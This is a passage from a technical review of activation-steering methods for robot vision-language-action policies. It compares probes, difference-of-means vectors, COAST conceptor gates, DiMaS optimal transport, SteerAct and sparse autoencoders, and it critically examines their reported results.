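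The table shows the median effect, in millimetres, of going from the strongest negative edit to the strongest positive one. Each edit was at most 4% of the activation's length. A positive number means the quantity moved in the intended direction.

| Quantity to increase | Best direction from simulator | Probe combined with action head | Probe for current value | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the hand | 9.5 | 9.8 | −4.2 | 0.6 |
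| Height of the white mug | 12.9 | 12.9 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Closeness of the white mug to its plate | 12.3 | 11.9 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
| Closeness of the other mug to its plate | 12.4 | 12.2 | 3.5 | −0.2 |
| Closeness of the hand to the white mug | 9.0 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Across all seven quantities tested, the combined direction steadily raised the quantity in 138 of 140 states. These were favourable cases, picked because the choice of chunk made the most difference in those states. But the combined direction almost matched the best one without using the simulator during steering.

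The ordinary probe often steered the policy in the wrong direction. Jeong and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the policy compensates for the present state indicated by its activations. If so, an edit that makes the hand seem too high could produce commands to lower it, much as warming a thermostat makes the heating shut off and the room cool.

This finding may not apply to Buurmeijer and colleagues' method, even though it also uses one fixed direction per observer and varies only the size of the edit. Their closed-loop observers predict features of the whole rollout, such as which grasp the robot will end up using, so changing the reading does more than misrepresent the robot's current state. They also edit the vision-language part of π0.5, while Jeong and colleagues edited the last step before the action head of a different model. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of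 direction on the same policy. Computing the derivative would take more computation in π0.5 than in OpenVLA-OFT, because it would have to pass through the whole action expert and its ten denoising steps instead of a small head.

Jeong and colleagues also steered one episode over six chunks, or 2.4 seconds, recomputing the direction before each chunk. Without steering, the hand ended up 11.8 cm from the white mug. Steering towards that mug reduced the distance to 9 cm, and steering away increased it to 20 cm. Steering towards the other mug reduced the hand's distance to it from 26.9 to 24.1 cm but did not change the robot's target, as the hand still moved towards the white mug first.

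Collecting the data for such a probe would be much harder outside a simulator. Trying 32 chunks at each of 404 states takes 12,928 short runs, and each run has to start with the mugs and the arm exactly where they were in that state.

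## Steering with contrasts between recorded attempts

One way to steer a policy is to sort recorded attempts into two sets, compare their activations, and steer the policy from one set towards the other. This is cruder than using a probe, which needs a measured quantity to predict, such as the height of a mug. But it can be used when the quantity that made an attempt fail is unknown, as it often is. The methods below don't update the policy's weights, but most require the robot to attempt the task first, and several need a success or failure label for each attempt.

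### The difference between two averages

The simplest contrast subtracts one average activation from the other and adds the result while the policy runs:

$$d = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{h\in D_+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{h \in D_-} h, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha d$$

Here $D_+$ holds activations from runs with the wanted behaviour, $D_-$ holds activations from runs without it, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. If the two averages are $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, the direction $d$ is $(2, 0)$. Any average difference between the two sets ends up in $d$, whether or not it causes the behaviour. For instance, successful attempts contain many images of an object already in the gripper, so a vector made from successes and failures may partly represent "the gripper is holding something".

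Makowski and colleagues used this method on AwareVLN, a navigation model that sometimes writes out its reasoning before it chooses a movement. In simulation, it reasoned in 12% of calls with its usual camera, but in only 3% with a fisheye camera mounted lower, like the one on their robot. They took the average activation for calls with reasoning and subtracted the average for calls that went straight to an action. They then added the difference in one layer at the first output token, where the model chooses whether to reason. The table shows how often the model reasoned with the fisheye camera, over 306 decisions.

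| Strength | Difference of averages | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 55% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 90% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 100% | 1.6% |

The random vectors had no such effect, so the direction matters. This control tested only how often the model reasons, not whether it then navigates successfully.

They ran over 40 real trials in 8 scenes. Each trial began with the unmodified policy. When it committed to a wrong turn or got stuck in a loop, an operator switched on the steering vector, computed entirely in simulation. Success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%. These percentages fit 43 trials in which the policy succeeded 16 times by itself and steering turned 16 of the other 27 trials into successes.

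Under this protocol the success rate could only go up, because nobody steered a run that was going well. The steered robot also benefited from a second chance and from a person noticing its mistake. Makowski and colleagues didn't test a random vector or a plain retry on the robot, though almost any disturbance might free it from a loop. The vector triggers reasoning, but we can't tell how many of the 16 rescues were due to it.

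### Conceptors and the COAST gate

Two sets of activations can have the same average and still differ. For example, if an activation alternates between −3 and 3 in successful attempts and stays at 0 in failed ones, both averages are zero. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how the activations vary.

They record one layer of the action expert during successful and failed attempts, and average over the positions in the action chunk. This gives one vector per denoising step. For each outcome they subtract the mean and compute the covariance matrix $R$, which describes how much the activations vary in every direction. From it they build a conceptor, a kind of soft filter that Herbert Jaeger introduced for recurrent networks in 2014:

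$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the "aperture", not a steering strength. It sets how much variance a direction needs to pass through. The conceptor scales a direction with variance $\lambda$ by $\lambda/(\lambda + \alpha^{-2})$, which is close to 1 for large variances and close to 0 for small ones.

Conceptors also have a soft version of logic. "Not $C$" is $I - C$, and "$A$ and $B$" is $(A^{-1} + B^{-1} - I)^{-1}$. COAST combines these into "success and not failure":

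$$C_{\text{steer}} = \big(C_{\text{success}}^{-1} + (I - C_{\text{failure}})^{-1} - I\big)^{-1}$$

While the robot runs, the method multiplies the activation by the gate $M = (1-\beta)I + \beta C_{\text{steer}}$, where $\beta$ is the steering strength and $\beta = 0$ leaves the activation unchanged.

This example uses two directions and $\alpha = 1$. The activations vary a lot along the first direction in both successful and failed attempts, but along the second only in successful ones.

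| | Shared direction | Success-only direction |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in successes | 9 | 1 |
| Variance in failures | 9 | 0 |
| Success conceptor | 9/10 = 0.90 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Failure conceptor | 0.90 | 0 |
| Not failure | 0.10 | 1 |
| Success and not failure | 1/(1/0.9 + 1/0.1 − 1) ≈ 0.10 | 1/(1/0.5 + 1/1 − 1) = 0.50 |
| Gate with β = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The shared direction has nine times the variance in successes, yet the gate suppresses it more, because failures vary along it too.

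The last row also shows that the gate never enlarges any part of the activation. A direction with no variance in successes gets a factor of 0.90, so COAST shrinks the whole activation and shrinks the success-only directions least. The gate has no target to steer towards, although Miao and colleagues describe this as steering towards success. Miao and colleagues centre each set on its own mean, so the conceptors discard the difference between the means, which is all the previous method uses. Combining the two methods would be natural, but they don't report trying it.

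They test three versions. One applies the same gate at every denoising step, one has a separate gate for each step, and one leaves out the failures and uses $C_{\text{success}}$ alone.

### Results on simulated and real robots

For each task, Miao and colleagues report using 15 rollouts to fit the gate and choose its settings, then 30 rollouts with different starting conditions for testing. The table gives average success rates. RoboCasa is a set of simulated kitchens whose layout, objects and lighting change with every episode. Diffusion Policy is a robot policy without a large vision-language model. "One direction" is the difference of averages.

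| Method | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | π0.5, RoboCasa | GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 43% | 40% | 59% | 32% |
| Fine-tuning | 40% | 31% | 50% | – |
| One direction | 47% | 42% | 62% | 36% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 60% | 49% | 69% | 42% |
| COAST, same gate throughout | 76% | 55% | 75% | 45% |
| COAST, gate per step | 80% | 55% | 71% | 46% |
| COAST, successes only | 63% | 56% | 73% | 39% |

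The largest gain, from 43% to 80%, comes from a policy that was still early in its fine-tuning. Fully trained policies fail too rarely on LIBERO-10 to supply failures, so Miao and colleagues stopped training π0.5 after 2,000 of 30,000 steps, and after 5,000 for MetaWorld, a set of simpler tabletop tasks. *DiMaS* (Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fully fine-tuned π0.5 completes 96% of LIBERO-10 without steering. Anyone who has the demonstrations would therefore get better results by finishing the fine-tuning.

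RoboCasa is a more realistic test because the policies tested there had finished training and still often failed. The gains were 14 to 16 points. Subtracting the failures helped a lot on LIBERO-10 but made no difference to π0.5 in RoboCasa.

Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly in this comparison, which tested only a weak form of it. The policy trained only on its own successes, so it practised what it could already do. On one LIBERO-10 task, placing two mugs on two plates, it had succeeded once in 15 attempts. Fine-tuning used the same 15 rollouts as COAST according to the main text, but 30 according to an appendix. Either way, the comparison is weak evidence about fine-tuning on new human demonstrations.

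One-direction steering was also at a disadvantage. Miao and colleagues tried it on π0.5 only in layer 11, at four strengths, whereas COAST could also use layer 5 and did so on six of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks. But Miao and colleagues picked the best strength for one-direction and sparse-autoencoder steering after seeing the test results, which inflates those methods' scores.

*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* tested π0.5 on a real DROID arm with three tasks: opening a drawer, closing a microwave and putting a toy duck in a cabinet. Each task had 15 trials. The paper's conference listing reports an average gain of about 40 percentage points, which is unlikely to be luck over 45 trials. With a single successful attempt to learn from, the steered policy closed the microwave in 46% of trials. But COAST was the only steering method tested on the real arm, so the trials don't show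 that its gate was necessary.

### Gains from tuning

Miao and colleagues write that they chose COAST's layer, aperture and strength for each task on the fitting rollouts and used the test rollouts only for the final score. Several details don't fit this account. All 30 COAST success rates for π0.5 on the LIBERO-10 tasks are multiples of 1/15, although about half the possible results from 30 rollouts are not. The unsteered success rate of 43% matches that of the fitting rollouts, which had 65 successes in 150. An appendix also calls the LIBERO-10 settings "oracle-selected", meaning they had the best success rate in the sweep.

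If each score is the best of a sweep with 15 rollouts per setting, luck alone would raise it considerably. Two layers, five apertures and three strengths make 30 settings. Even if none of them had any effect, keeping the best result for each task would give an average of roughly 66%, more than half of the way from 43% to 80%.

Luck can't explain the whole gain, however. On the two-mug task, success rose from 1 in 15 to 9 in 15, which trying 30 useless settings would almost never produce. Miao and colleagues also built a control gate with the same weights but random directions. On 26 MetaWorld tasks, the unsteered π0.5 scored 58%, the random gate 55%, one-direction steering 68% and COAST 80%. The directions therefore probably matter, but I expect the gain on fresh rollouts to be smaller than the reported one.

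They also fitted a gate on one task and used it on another. For each target task, they list the two sources that produced the largest measured gains, but someone with a new task wouldn't know in advance which source to pick. The listed gains can't be right as described. For example, putting soup and cream cheese in a basket succeeded 80% of the time without steering and supposedly gained 67 points, which would put it above 100%. All the figures become possible if the researchers subtracted the source task's baseline instead of the target's. On that reading, the first-listed sources raised LIBERO-10 success by about 29 points on average, compared with 39 for gates fitted on the task itself.

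Miao and colleagues attribute transfer to similarities in how the two tasks fail. As evidence, they report that the overlap of the failure conceptors correlates with the gain, at 0.30 on LIBERO-10 and 0.49 on RoboCasa. If they computed those gains with the same subtraction, the correlation needs checking again.

### Matching whole distributions

Khayatan and colleagues wanted to control how fast and how high a robot moves, not whether it succeeds. They argue that adding one fixed vector is too crude for this, because the activations for fast and slow movements have distributions with different shapes.

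For example, suppose one-dimensional activations are 1, 2 and 3 for slow movement and 10, 10.5 and 11 for fast movement. The averages differ by 8.5, and adding 8.5 to the slow values gives 9.5, 10.5 and 11.5. These have the same average as the fast values but are too spread out. Optimal transport instead pairs each slow value with a fast one to minimise the total squared distance. It sends 1 to 10, 2 to 10.5 and 3 to 11, which reproduces the fast set exactly.

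DiMaS does this with activations from the second-to-last layer of the action expert:

1. Label each activation with the speed of the command that the policy predicted at that position.
2. Keep the slowest quarter and the fastest quarter, and compute the transport between them.
3. At run time, let a linear classifier check whether the current activation $h$ already belongs to the wanted set. If it does, leave it alone.
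4. Otherwise find the nearest recorded activation $P(h)$ in the unwanted set, look up where the transport $T$ sends it, and move part of the way there:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\, T(P(h))$$

The default is $\alpha = 0.5$. At $\alpha = 1$, a value built from recordings completely replaces the live activation close to the output. This resembles the injections that made π0.5 replay old commands, which may be why success falls as $\alpha$ rises.

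In LIBERO, DiMaS sped up and slowed down both π0.5 and SmolVLA, and increased and reduced π0.5's vertical movement. Most tasks still succeeded when it changed speed. Reducing vertical movement lowered success more, since an arm that stays low can't lift an object into a basket. On the longer LIBERO-10 tasks, slowing π0.5 reduced success from 96% to 90%.

A transport learned on one LIBERO suite to slow the arm usually slowed it on a different suite too. Speeding up transferred poorly, and raising vertical movement worked in even fewer cases. Häon and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they steered neurons. Khayatan and colleagues suggest that successful movements slow down and descend before a grasp, so steering in that direction strengthens what the policy already does.

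The case against fixed directions is less convincing. Their difference-of-averages baseline edited only the vision-language part, while DiMaS edited the action expert. The only linear method they tried in the expert moves an activation just far enough to change a regression's prediction, much like the linear observers of Buurmeijer and colleagues. They also plotted SmolVLA's activations and found that shifts along a classifier's direction never made the cloud of activations for fast motion match the cloud for slow motion. But a classifier's direction need not be the difference of averages, and the arm can slow down without the clouds matching. Jeong and colleagues also steered successfully with a linear shift along their best direction.

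The experiments also lack a much simpler baseline, scaling the commands directly. Each command is a displacement of the hand, so multiplying it by 0.8 would slow the arm without changing any activations.

### Changing the edit over time

The methods so far apply the same rule throughout an attempt. In *SteerAct*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) try to intervene only when an attempt starts to look like a failure. They use one fixed direction per task, taken from a single sparse autoencoder feature, and vary when and how strongly they add it.

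To compare attempts of different lengths, SteerAct records only how the feature's activation rises and falls, not its size. Any three successive readings fall into one of six orders. For instance, readings of 5, 2 and 3 go high, low, middle. SteerAct counts how often each order occurs, both for neighbouring readings and for every second reading. These counts and a few other statistics give 18 numbers that summarise the attempt so far.

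SteerAct uses 24 labelled attempts to pick the feature whose fingerprints best separate successes from failures. During a new attempt, it steers only if the history is long enough and similar enough to the recordings for a comparison, and if the history's fingerprint is closer to the failures than to the successes. It then predicts the effect of several positive and negative steering strengths and applies the one it predicts will bring the fingerprint closest to the successes.

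Zhou and colleagues ran 200 new rollouts per task on two simulated benchmarks, RoboTwin 2.0 for two-armed robots and DexJoCo for robot hands. They tested π0.5 and Fast-WAM, a world-action model, and implemented COAST for comparison.

| Setting | Unsteered | COAST | SteerAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, RoboTwin 2.0 (9 tasks) | 69.0% | 68.4% | 77.7% |
| π0.5, DexJoCo (9 tasks) | 62.3% | 65.3% | 71.9% |
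| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin 2.0 | 69.3% | 69.6% | 78.6% |
| Fast-WAM, DexJoCo | 23.3% | 23.9% | 26.8% |
| π0.5, three tasks on a real robot | 31.1% | 21.1% | 52.2% |

SteerAct's gains are moderate but come from far more rollouts than COAST's original results. The real-robot tests used 90 trials per method, and SteerAct's gain over the unsteered policy in those tests is statistically significant.

COAST does poorly in this table. With COAST, the real robot succeeded less often and never pushed a cube across a line, which it did in 20% of trials without steering. The test isn't entirely fair, because Zhou and colleagues used what they call the positive-only variant and were promoting a competing method. Still, the result adds to the doubts about how large COAST's gains would be on new rollouts.

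Varying the edit over time can help, depending on what varies. Zhou and colleagues removed the checks one at a time on VLABench, another simulated benchmark, and ran 1,600 rollouts for each version.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Both checks | 36.1% |
| Without the check for failure | 29.9% |
| Steering always starts after 20 decisions | 24.9% |
| Unsteered | 23.6% |
| Without the check for enough similar history | 23.1% |
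| No checks | 22.4% |

These differences are large, and they support choosing the moment carefully. Without the checks, the edit did nothing useful.

Adjusting the strength mattered much less. On RoboTwin 2.0, fixed strengths of 1 and 2 scored 75.8% and 75.7%, against 77.7% for the adaptive version, a difference that could be due to chance. Adjustment may help so little because the fingerprint records only the order of the readings. After readings of 5 and 2, for example, the fingerprint is the same whether an edit brings the next reading to 3 or 4.

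Zhou and colleagues don't report testing a random feature with the same checks, so any well-timed disturbance might produce part of the benefit. They do show that the choice of layer matters. Steering the vision-language part of π0.5 gave 77.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, while steering the action expert gave 70.9%. Miao and colleagues had argued that the action expert is the bottleneck, and Khayatan and colleagues also got their best results there. The goals differ, though. Speed is a property of each command and is easy to change near the output, while finishing a task may depend more on which target the policy selects.

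### Attempts, labels and tuning

The table lists what each method needs besides a working policy.

| Method | Recordings | Source of the labels | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages (Makowski and colleagues) | Simulated decisions with and without reasoning | The model's own output | An operator to notice failures on the robot |
| COAST | 15 attempts per task | Simulator or a person | More attempts to choose the settings |
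| DiMaS | 50 simulated episodes for one suite | The policy's own commands | About 85 minutes of computing |
| SteerAct | 24 attempts per task | Simulator or a person | A sparse autoencoder trained beforehand |

DiMaS could probably work without new robot time. Its labels come from the commands the policy predicts, so existing demonstrations would be enough if someone ran them through the frozen policy. Success and failure labels are harder to get this way, because demonstrations are mostly successes and come from a person rather than the policy.

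Tuning COAST can require far more than the 15 attempts. The full sweep for π0.5 on LIBERO-10 has 240 settings per task, or 3,600 rollouts at 15 each. Miao and colleagues found a way to choose the layer and aperture from the conceptors alone, which reached about 92% of the best success rate in the sweep and left 18 settings to test, or 270 rollouts. That many rollouts are easy to run in simulation but would take several days on a physical robot if someone has to reset the objects by hand each time.

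The method also needs recordings of both successes and failures. π0-FAST had failed every time on four MetaWorld tasks, so Miao and colleagues could only suppress the failure directions. With the best settings, the success rates were 38%, 12%, 6% and 0%. A policy that usually succeeds has the opposite problem, which is worse on a real robot because collecting enough failures means letting the robot make mistakes such as spilling coffee.

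## Sparse autoencoders and the data they need

SteerAct takes its steering direction from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the policy's activations before steering. The policy stays frozen, but SAEs are not strictly training-free, and training one takes far more recordings than COAST and SteerAct use to fit their edits. Even so, SAEs show what a laboratory might gain by recording more activations.

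### From neurons to features

The word lists of single neurons often mix meanings, such as "low" and "high". A likely reason is superposition. A policy represents far more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes parts of many quantities and each quantity spreads over several numbers, as Ahmed and colleagues explain. An SAE is meant to undo this mixing. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as the activation has numbers, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them.

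*Llama Scope* (2024), which describes SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1, gives the standard equations. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a code $f$, with one number per feature, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation $\hat x$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature has its own direction in $W_{\text{dec}}$, and its number in the code sets how much of that direction the decoder adds. Training minimises

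$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises active features. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions.

Suppose the activation is $(3, 4)$, the dictionary contains the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and $\lambda = 1$.

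| Features used | Code | Reconstruction | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 3 and 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Third | 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Third, a little weaker | 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The last row has the lowest possible loss. The penalty favours one feature over two, but it also makes the reconstruction slightly too short. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features, often 64 per activation. This avoids the shortening but still loses whatever those features can't express.

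A neuron's value vector is fixed in the weights, while an SAE learns its directions from recordings and can combine the output of many neurons. The features are unlabeled, so someone still has to work out what each one means.

### An autoencoder trained on text

Researchers can work around the shortage of robot data by using an existing SAE trained on text. Khan, Boskov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions* with Magma, a VLA built on the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They inserted a public SAE for layer 25 of that language model at the same layer of Magma.

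They then recorded pairs of similar inputs that differed in whether the gripper should open or close. Averaging the differences between the codes gave a steering vector:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x_i^{\text{open}}) - f(x_i^{\text{close}})\big]$$

At run time, they added a multiple of $v$ to the code at the last action token, decoded the result and replaced the original activation with it. In a simulated task of putting a carrot on a plate, the steered policy opened its gripper more often. Feature 4909 was among the strongest in the vector, but amplifying it also activated many other features.

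This is a promising result for an SAE that needed no robot data, but the evidence is thin. The test covers one task and one yes-or-no behaviour. Khan and colleagues don't report a comparison with a random direction. They also don't report task success, which matters because the robot can't carry a carrot if its gripper stays open. Replacing the whole activation also adds the SAE's reconstruction error, which may be large because Magma's training on images and actions changed the language model. That error alone might move the gripper, and it is unclear whether their baseline also used the SAE.

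### General and memorised features

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained SAEs on the activations of robot policies. They found features for movements, features for objects, and features that respond only to particular episodes. In tests on a DROID arm, editing π0.5's features changed which object the robot chose when the instruction was empty.

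They used four statistics to separate general features from memorised ones: the share of episodes in which a feature is active, how often it switches on, how long it stays on, and how strong it is. A feature that turns on briefly whenever the gripper closes, whatever the object, would count as general, while one that stays on throughout a single demonstration would count as memorised. Ahmed and colleagues report that at most one feature in ten is general, and fewer than one in 200 in OpenVLA.

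Swann and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a policy on a small dataset increases memorisation. Larger and more varied datasets produced more general features, as did knowledge insulation, which blocks the action expert's training signal from reaching the vision-language part. These results are consistent with the lock-in that Huang and colleagues found. The data problem therefore lies partly in the policy, because if a policy has memorised its demonstrations, training the SAE on more data will only help it capture that memorisation more accurately.

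Ahmed and colleagues dispute how common memorised features are. They point out that Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens of a frame into one vector before training the SAE. Most of those tokens are image patches. In a frame with 500 patches and ten words, for example, the words would make up about 2% of the average, so features that describe the scene would dominate.

Their own SAE encodes every token separately. They fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", and named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true nearly every time the feature was active. Many names still held for new starting positions and for a task absent from the SAE's training data. No names held when they applied the same rule to single neurons, individual numbers in the activation, or random directions.

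The two findings may be compatible, because a dictionary with tens of thousands of features can contain hundreds of general ones even if most of its features are memorised. The definitions of a general feature also differ. A feature can reliably predict "gripper closing next" from new starting positions without being active in most of a dataset's episodes.

*Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) kept the four statistics and added three more to find features that predict the future. It compared seven policies, including world-action models, which learn to predict future observations as well as actions. The clearest predictive features appeared in models that predict the future before choosing an action. However, one of the new statistics measures whether a feature's direction resembles later activations. In a slowly changing scene, a feature that describes the present would probably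 score well too.

### Choosing features by events in a rollout

Jin and colleagues used an unlabelled set of 50 rollouts per task, or 500 for each LIBERO suite, and identified the key moments from the robot's movement. They approximated the path of the hand with straight lines, using the fewest points that kept the lines close to the original path. This left about four to seven key moments per rollout, typically where the arm reaches, grasps or lets go. They grouped similar moments within each task by image, robot state and time, and discarded groups that appeared in fewer than half the rollouts.

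The researchers then scored each feature by how sharply its activation rose, fell or spiked within five steps of these events. A constant activation scored zero, however strong it was. For comparison, they ranked features by average activity over the whole task and picked others at random. They switched off the chosen features one at a time and ran five rollouts per task for each one. The table gives average success rates over the four LIBERO suites.

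| Where the feature was | No edit | Chosen by events | Chosen by average activity | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68% | 49% | 64% | 69% |
| π0.5, vision-language part (four layers) | 97% | 94–96% | 94–97% | 96% |
| π0.5, action expert (four layers) | 96% | 0–15% | 0% | 73–96% |

In OpenVLA, the events clearly helped to find features that matter, and the two rankings shared only 5% of their top features. In π0.5's action expert, the events added nothing, because removing any highly active feature stopped the robot from working. This shows that the expert is fragile but doesn't show what the features mean. In both policies, removing features chosen for one task did about as much damage on another, so these features probably correspond to movements that many tasks share.

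Switching a feature off can show that a policy needs it, but users usually want to adjust behaviour. Jin and colleagues scaled single features up and down in two tasks that involve lifting a bowl. Multiplying one feature by 1.5 raised the lift by 6.1 cm in the first task, and another raised it by 7.2 cm in the second. The robot completed all 50 of these trials. However, the researchers had tried six features per task, and one of the two that worked came from the random sample. Events therefore help less in finding useful controls than in finding features the policy needs.

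They also trained SAEs on recordings from the real robot as it approached red or yellow chips. Suppressing features in the last layer of the action expert moved the arm away from the chips named in the instruction, but did not reliably control which colour the arm chose.

### When a good reconstruction breaks the policy

An SAE can reconstruct a policy's activations almost perfectly and still make the policy fail. Jin and colleagues' SAE for layer 16 of OpenVLA recovered 99.9% of the variance, but the policy failed every task when they ran it on the reconstructed activations, without editing any feature. Even in the last layer, using the reconstructions reduced the success rate from 68% to 35%.

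OpenVLA's action tokens are part of the cause. A small error can move a command into a neighbouring bin, which affects the next token. The failed policy usually settled on movements close to zero. The camera image then stayed the same, so the policy kept predicting no movement. π0.5, which outputs continuous commands, kept a success rate of at least 95% at every layer tested.

The usual measure of reconstruction is also a poor guide to control, because it weights errors equally in every direction. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) measures an error $e$ by its effect on the policy's output, which to first order is $e \cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the action. If $g = (0.1, 5)$, an error of $(0, 1)$ changes the log-probability 50 times as much as an error of $(1, 0)$, although both have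 the same length.

A code with fewer active features is easier for a person to read, but it can also make the policy fail more often. Grant and colleagues ran π0.5 on SAE reconstructions from two layers of its action expert, allowing either 32 or 128 active features. With 32, the robot completed 109 of 240 attempts, against 210 without the SAE. With 128, it completed 205, against 206 without.

### Averaging over action tokens

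The largest losses came from averaging over action positions. Grant and colleagues trained some SAEs on each position separately and others on the average of all positions (π0.5 has 50). When they used an SAE trained on the average, they wrote the same reconstruction back to every position. The table shows success rates averaged over layers and LIBERO suites.

| Model | Without an SAE | SAE on each position | SAE on the average |
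|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 90% | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95% | 80% | 7% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 84% | 80% | 83% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 67% | 66% |
| X-VLA | 95% | 51% | 80% |

The averaged SAE for π0.5 still recovered more than 95% of the variance, but that score apparently measures variance in the average, not in the 50 different vectors it replaced. The policy uses the differences between those vectors to distinguish commands for the approach from commands for the grasp, and the robot can't act without them.

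Averaging activations across positions barely reduced the performance of GR00T and SmolVLA, presumably because their activations are similar from one position to the next. X-VLA performed better with averaging, perhaps because reconstructing each position separately adds different errors at each one. But averaging can still destroy information that ordinary rollouts don't test. When Grant and colleagues removed X-VLA's instruction and tried to restore the goal by steering, they succeeded in 54 of 90 episodes with an SAE applied to each position, but in only 2 with an SAE applied to the average.

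### Adding only the change

An edit does not have to replace the activation. If $z$ is the original code and $z'$ the edited one, we can write back only the difference between their reconstructions:

$$h \leftarrow h + \text{Dec}(z') - \text{Dec}(z)$$

Whatever the SAE failed to capture stays in $h$. With no edit, the two reconstructions cancel and the policy runs unchanged. Jin and colleagues used this formula for their feature edits, so they could test features in OpenVLA's last layer even though the full reconstruction halved the policy's success rate.

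The formula also preserves the differences between the positions' values. Suppose three positions hold the values 2, 4 and 9, and we want to raise their average by 1.

| Edit | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Write back the new average | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Add the change | 3 | 5 | 10 |

In single-layer tests of averaged SAEs, adding the change to the activation instead of replacing it raised success from 0% to 73% in OpenVLA-OFT, from 2% to 82% in GR00T and from 3% to 100% in X-VLA. Grant and colleagues did not try this on π0.5. The low starting figures for GR00T and X-VLA are strange because both models averaged at least 80% with replacement. The layers tested here may have been unusually fragile.

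A high success rate after adding only the change is also weak evidence that the SAE is good, because even a useless SAE would pass this test if no feature were edited. Grant and colleagues write that adding only the change makes no difference for SAEs on separate positions. But by the formula, it should also remove the reconstruction loss of those SAEs and restore π0.5's success rate from 81% to 90%.

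The collapse to 3% is therefore weak evidence about linear steering. Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller also reads an average over positions, but it adds the same correction at every position, as in the last row of the table. An approach and a grasp may need different corrections, so this edit may be too crude, but it doesn't erase the difference between them.

### Features the policy can lose

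When Grant and colleagues removed single features associated with a concept, success often didn't change at all. This happened in 28% of concept-task combinations in SmolVLA, 54% in π0.5, 59% in GR00T, 82% in X-VLA and 92% in OpenVLA-OFT. They suggest that each concept is spread over several features, so the others can make up for the missing one.

That is plausible, but a feature could also be irrelevant to the task, or removing it could change the robot's movement without making the task fail. A null result therefore doesn't show that the policy ignores the concept. π0.5 and GR00T were also fragile elsewhere, since in most layers of their action networks at least 40% of removals cut success by 50 percentage points or more.

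A clear label also did not show that a feature was important. In π0.5 on LIBERO-Object, removing a feature chosen for its link to a concept left the success rate at 93%, while removing one that tracked the motor commands lowered it by 14 points.

Multiplying an inactive feature has no effect because its activation is zero. To introduce a concept that the policy isn't currently representing, a user has to add to the activation or set it to a chosen value.

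### Features with more than one dimension

An SAE feature has a single direction, but many quantities in robotics have several dimensions, such as the three-dimensional position of the hand. An ordinary SAE tends to cover such a space with many separate features, each active in a small region, and nothing in the dictionary shows that they represent the same quantity.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* (October 2026) replaces each direction with a small block of directions that switch on or off together. The block's strength shows how strongly the feature is present, and the position within the block gives the feature's value. In the VLA MolmoAct2, individual blocks captured the position of the hand, the robot's joint state, and a space of fruits and vegetables.

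The researchers trained these blocks, and ordinary SAEs for comparison, on about 52 million activations from 45,344 episodes. Grant and colleagues used 500,000 activations per SAE. The new dataset averages about 1,150 activations per episode, which may be just a few frames, so its main advantage is probably the variety of episodes.

To test whether features could control the policy, the researchers placed two objects at opposite ends of a table and told the policy to pick up one. They searched for the smallest set of features that would redirect the first predicted chunk towards the other object, then tried the same features in 52 new comparisons. The results table gives the effect of the chosen features as a share of the effect of patching in the full activations.

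| Where they edited | Blocks needed | Effect | SAE features needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The noun, layer 3 | 2.2 | 84% | 3.5 | 82% |
| Image patches, layer 7 | 20.4 | 85% | 36.3 | 97% |
| Action readout, layer 23 | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 | 98% |

The blocks needed fewer features, but each block contains three numbers, so they used about 61 numbers on the image patches, compared with 36 for the SAE. They also had a smaller effect. This test supports the claim that blocks organise features more conveniently, but not the claim that they steer better. The ordinary SAEs did surprisingly well, perhaps because of the larger dataset. Nobody seems to have trained the same SAE on both amounts of data and compared how well it steers.

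### Detecting failures

Ahmed and colleagues use SAE features to detect when an attempt is going wrong. Their monitor records whether each named feature is active, what fraction of the time it was active over three recent windows of different lengths, and how often it has been switching on and off. A logistic model, fitted on successful and failed episodes, combines these numbers into a score. The alarm goes off when the score stays above a threshold for several frames in a row.

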